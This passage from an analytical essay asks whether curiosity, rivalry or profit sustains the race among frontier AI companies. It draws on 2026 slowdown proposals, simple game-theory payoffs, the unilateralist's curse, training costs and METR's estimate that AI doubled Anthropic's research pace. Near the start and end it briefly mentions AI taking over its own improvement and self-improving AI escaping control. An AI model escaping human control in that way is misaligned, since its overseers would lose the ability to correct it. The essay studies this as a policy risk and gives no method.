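Some of what he asked for has happened. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, encouraged similar steps across the industry. He also said the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He now proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and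 undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be so great, and he believed it was possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

None of this had visibly slowed the work. Kahn reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October, though the true change could have been anything from a 30% increase to a tripling.

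### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, two days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI. It proposes that companies coordinate a slowdown by agreeing on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and staying within them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would score 2.

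OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, as logarithms, so they can be below 1. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the company's newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for limits but did not say where the first one should be or when it should begin. He also wanted companies to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

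The measure covers only pretraining, which is a serious gap. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training and by teaching models to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also split text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

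Altman supported the idea, and staff at METR welcomed the figures. At the end of November, Don't Worry About the Vase was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. It noted that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of what models can do but had not named a specific alternative measure.

### What the appeals imply about motives

An executive who keeps building out of fear of competitors would refuse to slow down alone but would agree to if everyone else did too. Someone who builds for enjoyment should care little what competitors do. Amodei's plan is close to what the fearful executive would propose. The only step he took alone was to let evaluators in, and the steps that would limit the pace of development depend on other companies and governments.

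Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" does not depend on what competitors do, but he did not define the phrase, and he said OpenAI's own efforts would not be enough. In a comment on the July statement, his colleague Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If these people mean what they say, rivalry, more than curiosity, keeps frontier companies from slowing down.

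The inference is about what would change a company's decision, and everyone who makes that decision could still be strongly curious. A scientist may be happy to postpone one absorbing problem when another is available, and Amodei's slowdown would provide many. Most signatories of the July statement do not run companies, and they may have very different motives from the executives who signed it. Their signatures also do not show how they would react if a limit closed down their own project.

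Money is another possible explanation. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could welcome an agreement that kept everyone in roughly their current positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, emphasizes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and thinks that new technologies generally develop in whatever direction makes money.

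### Cheap promises and cautious people

An executive who secretly loved the race could promise to slow down if everyone else did, look responsible, and never have to keep the promise as long as someone refused. The conditional appeals are much weaker evidence of a wish to slow down than a company's decision to slow down alone would be. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person.

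Some of the steps did have drawbacks for the companies. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and evaluators with employee-like access may find things a company would rather keep quiet. But neither step requires the company to train a weaker model or delay a release. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, to act on its principles. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not allow METR to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Such an examination would have made Amodei's claim easier for outsiders to judge.

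Anthropic's strategy may also intensify the competition that it says prevents it from stopping. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe.

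People who resign give up more than people who sign statements, but they are not typical of their colleagues. Coxon was presumably among the most worried people at Anthropic, as Rotblat was among the most troubled at Los Alamos. Their departures show that some scientists can leave absorbing work, but are little evidence of how strongly it attracts those who stay. Scientists who agree about the danger may also choose differently. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but stayed at Anthropic to work on the problem.

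## How researchers' curiosity could sustain a race between companies

Most people who enjoy AI research do not decide how fast their company moves, so their curiosity can sustain a race only if it influences the people who do. A simple game shows how much difference this influence could make.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to pause or race. The illustrative scores below reflect everything a laboratory's leaders care about, including profit and safety. If both pause, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing alone scores lower than a joint pause because these leaders think a system built in a hurry might harm them too.

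A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, because a laboratory that broke the pause alone would fall from 5 to 4, and one that dropped out of the race alone would fall from 2 to 0. The right choice for a laboratory depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. If the chance that the other will pause is *q*, pausing yields 5*q* on average and racing yields 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pausing is better when *q* is more than two-thirds.

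Now suppose that racing also brings a pleasure of discovery worth 2. A laboratory that races alone gets 6, and each gets 4 if both race. Each laboratory now does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 6 rather than 5 if the other pauses and 4 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and get 4 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory would race even if it were certain that the other would pause, so the race can continue without either fearing the other.

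The trap disappears if researchers enjoy their work during a pause just as much as they enjoy racing. They might, for example, study how existing models work. Adding 2 to the value of pausing as well makes a joint pause worth 7, while racing alone is still worth 6, so a joint pause is stable again.

| One laboratory's choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 0 |
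| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with the pleasure of discovery | 6 | 4 |
| Pause, with the same pleasure | 7 | 2 |

Interesting work during a pause doesn't end a race that has already begun. Stopping alone would cut a laboratory's payoff from 4 to 2, so each would still stop only if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other would too.

In this example, the outcome depends on how much more enjoyable racing is than pausing. If the difference is less than 1, a joint pause can hold, though it requires more trust. With a difference of 0.5, each laboratory must believe there is more than a five-sixths chance that the other will pause. If the difference is between 1 and 3, an informal pause collapses, but both laboratories would still gain from an agreement enforced by a third party. If it is above 3, they would reject even an enforced agreement.

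This makes conditional offers to slow down harder to interpret. A chief executive who gets 2 from the pleasure of racing would break an informal promise to pause, but would have a sincere reason to ask the government to bind everyone, because the payoff is 5 if everyone pauses and 4 if everyone races. A public call for enforceable limits could therefore come from someone who fears competitors or loves the work.

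Curiosity changes the outcome only when the other motives for and against racing are fairly evenly balanced. If the profit from winning raised the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 7, both laboratories would race even if no one in them were curious about the work.

### The keenest group decides

When many groups could do something dangerous, the decision may fall to whichever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

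In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each agent estimates it and may guess too high or too low. If the action is harmful, most agents will probably see that and hold back, but one large overestimate is enough for somebody to go ahead. The more agents there are, the more likely such an overestimate becomes. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even if everyone is altruistic and unbiased.

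If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 40% for 10 groups and 92% for 50.

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI companies hire each other's staff and read the same papers, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all 50 groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 5%, the same as for a single group. The figure for a real industry is likely somewhere in between.

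Curiosity could worsen the curse by making the work look safer or more valuable than it is, as Bengio says happened to him. Suppose the groups' errors follow a bell curve, and their enthusiasm raises every estimate by half a standard deviation. That bias is small compared with the groups' usual disagreement and could go unnoticed in one researcher, but it raises the chance that a given group goes ahead from 5% to about 13%, and the chance that at least one of ten does from 40% to 74%.

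Rivalry can spread one group's mistake to others. Companies that had judged a project too dangerous may start it anyway once a competitor has, because holding back no longer prevents the work. Nearly everyone in such a race could truthfully say they were only responding to someone else, even if the first group started out of curiosity.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause that works only if everyone joins. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling a joint effort as the reverse of acting alone. If ten companies must all agree and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the agreement fails about 40% of the time.

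As a remedy, they propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. These people could discuss the decision with the others and accept a majority vote, as the biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 accepted a collective decision. They could also demand better evidence before acting. In one of the paper's examples, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, or one standard deviation.

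The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not show unilateral action to be harmful on the whole, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Mavericks made many discoveries that their contemporaries would have voted against. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped them. They think the danger may be greater now, because science rewards originality and being first.

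The objection is a good one for most of science, where a bad idea wastes some money and other people correct it. It is much weaker for a technology that might kill everyone, because there would be no later success to make up for the failure.

For now, few groups can train a frontier model, mainly because of the cost. If there are four such companies and each has the same 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is only 19%.

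### The price of a frontier model

Training the largest AI models takes money as well as curiosity. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Total investment is far larger, because companies also need computers to run experiments and serve customers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $1 trillion in spending on AI data centres over a few years. The Apollo programme cost about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, and the Manhattan Project less than a tenth of that. If 10,000 researchers each gave up $100,000 in salary a year to fund the work they love, they would need a thousand years to raise $1 trillion.

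The money for the race comes from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, about fifteenfold in total, and was growing even faster in the part of 2026 it covers. Companies use this revenue to buy more computing power, which lets them train models that bring in more revenue. This cycle doesn't depend on whether the people who train the models are curious about the work.

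Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks curiosity drove AI until companies took over. He argues that AI was largely an academic problem until about 2020, and that the people working on it wanted to understand intelligence and create it in a new form. If asked what it was for, they might vaguely mention new medicines or materials, but most gave little thought to the benefits or the dangers. Some of the world's largest companies then turned the field into an engineering and product business. Researchers still matter, he writes, but they "are no longer in charge of the process".

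In Aguirre's account, the companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, and even a small share of the world's spending on labour would be trillions of dollars a year. Governments fear that another country will gain a decisive military advantage. He thinks both motives rest on a belief that intelligence is power and that whoever holds it will use it well.

Investment trends fit Aguirre's argument well. Private investment in AI overtook public investment around the end of the 2010s, shortly before he thinks companies took charge. But he gives no comparable evidence about motives, and the academic researchers of the earlier period wanted recognition as well as answers. He also wrote the essay to persuade governments to stop the development of AGI, and that case is easier to make if the developers are greedy companies rather than curious scientists.

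Aguirre's claim that researchers are no longer in charge is less true of the people who run the companies. Hassabis and Amodei were both scientists before they ran companies. But Hassabis answers to Google and Amodei to Anthropic's shareholders, and neither could keep spending billions on a problem just because it was beautiful. If Aguirre is right, curiosity helps explain why the technology exists but explains little about why companies are now building it so quickly.

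### How curiosity could still affect the pace

Money cannot produce a better model without people who have ideas worth testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running.

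Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of what researchers' curiosity is worth to a company. Suppose researchers who love their work get 10% more done than equally able researchers who don't. A company with the less interested staff would need about 12% more computing power to keep up, or about $600 million a year if it spends $5 billion a year on experiments. Nobody has measured whether the difference is 10%, and some of it would overlap with the effects of talent and pay. But even a small effect on scarce researchers could be worth a lot to a company that spends this much on computing.

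Such researchers can leave for more interesting work, as several have, so managers have a reason to care whether they enjoy their work, even if the managers don't share that enjoyment. In the two-laboratory example, this is one way the pleasure of discovery can affect a company's decisions. A laboratory that breaks a joint pause could hire the other's most restless researchers, which makes racing alone more attractive. If the pause leaves those researchers enough absorbing work, far fewer of them will want to leave.

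Founders can also raise money for what interests them. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI. When DeepMind started in 2010, there were no chatbots to sell and few people expected AGI soon, so market demand can hardly explain why its founders chose that problem. They only needed to persuade a few rich people to fund it. Their curiosity helped direct investors' money towards AGI.

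This influence probably weakens as a company grows. A founder can raise a few million dollars with an exciting idea, but investors who provide billions will want to see customers or a lead over competitors.

Cheaper methods could also sustain a race, because they let more people try. Suppose only four companies can now afford to train a particular dangerous model, and better algorithms later make it affordable for fifty groups. If each group still has an independent 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does rises from 19% to 92%. Some groups might pay for it with university funds or their own savings, and they would not need to expect a profit.

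These groups might not compete at the frontier, because large companies can use the same cheaper methods to build something bigger. But a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one appears. Cheap models can also push the leaders to move faster. Todd points out that fierce competition from open-source developers limits what companies can charge for their models, which gives them a strong reason to keep releasing better ones.

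### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now do some of the work that used to depend on researchers' interest and patience. The best public evidence of how much this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

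The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

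METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, or about 40% of current progress. People and computing power would account for most of the current progress. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

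Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, which by the same simple arithmetic is less than a quarter of current progress. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration would have come from that. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but that conclusion does not cover computing power for experiments.

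Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". A company would redact such information whether it was worried about safety or about its lead.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

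A small METR experiment measured more directly how much time AI can save. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Participants were given a task with a clear measure of success, so they did not have to decide what was worth working on.

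AI has been much worse at that kind of decision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one test had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Companies can train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

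Human curiosity may therefore matter less for getting the work done and more for choosing what to work on. A researcher no longer needs to be fascinated by a problem to get through weeks of tedious programming, because an AI agent can do that work. But someone still has to think of the problem and care enough to have it investigated. In Sauermann and Cohen's survey of industrial scientists, motives likewise seemed to affect which problems people chose more than how many hours they worked.

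AI also makes curiosity easier to satisfy. Hinton could test a thirty-year-old idea in minutes, and a researcher with a thousand agents can follow up hunches that would never have justified a month of a colleague's time. Some of these experiments will speed up progress, and others will just be fun. Kwa (2026), also of METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues disagreed. One caveat is that people may write some of the extra code because they enjoy working with AI.

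Humans may not stay better than AI at choosing problems for long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life".

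If AI takes over the choice of problems as well, most researchers will lose the bargaining power that now makes their curiosity matter to managers. A company that can replace its researchers with agents doesn't need to keep them interested in the work. It also has less reason to worry about their consciences, because it could easily replace the skills lost in a resignation like Coxon's. Companies would still need money for chips, so their funders would have even more influence over the pace of development.

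Automation would remove the researchers' pleasure from the payoffs in the two-laboratory example, unless the leaders shared it. A joint pause would then be stable again if the other payoffs stayed the same, but automation could also raise what a laboratory gains by racing alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, a laboratory that keeps going while the other pauses could gain a lead that the other never closes. Leaders who valued that lead enough to raise the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 7 would race even without curiosity.

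Leaders who thought self-improving AI would probably escape their control might instead lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A joint pause would then be much more stable, and would hold unless racing were more enjoyable than pausing by at least 3. The curiosity of the few people still deciding what to build would matter most, and they might find self-improving AI the most interesting problem they had ever seen.
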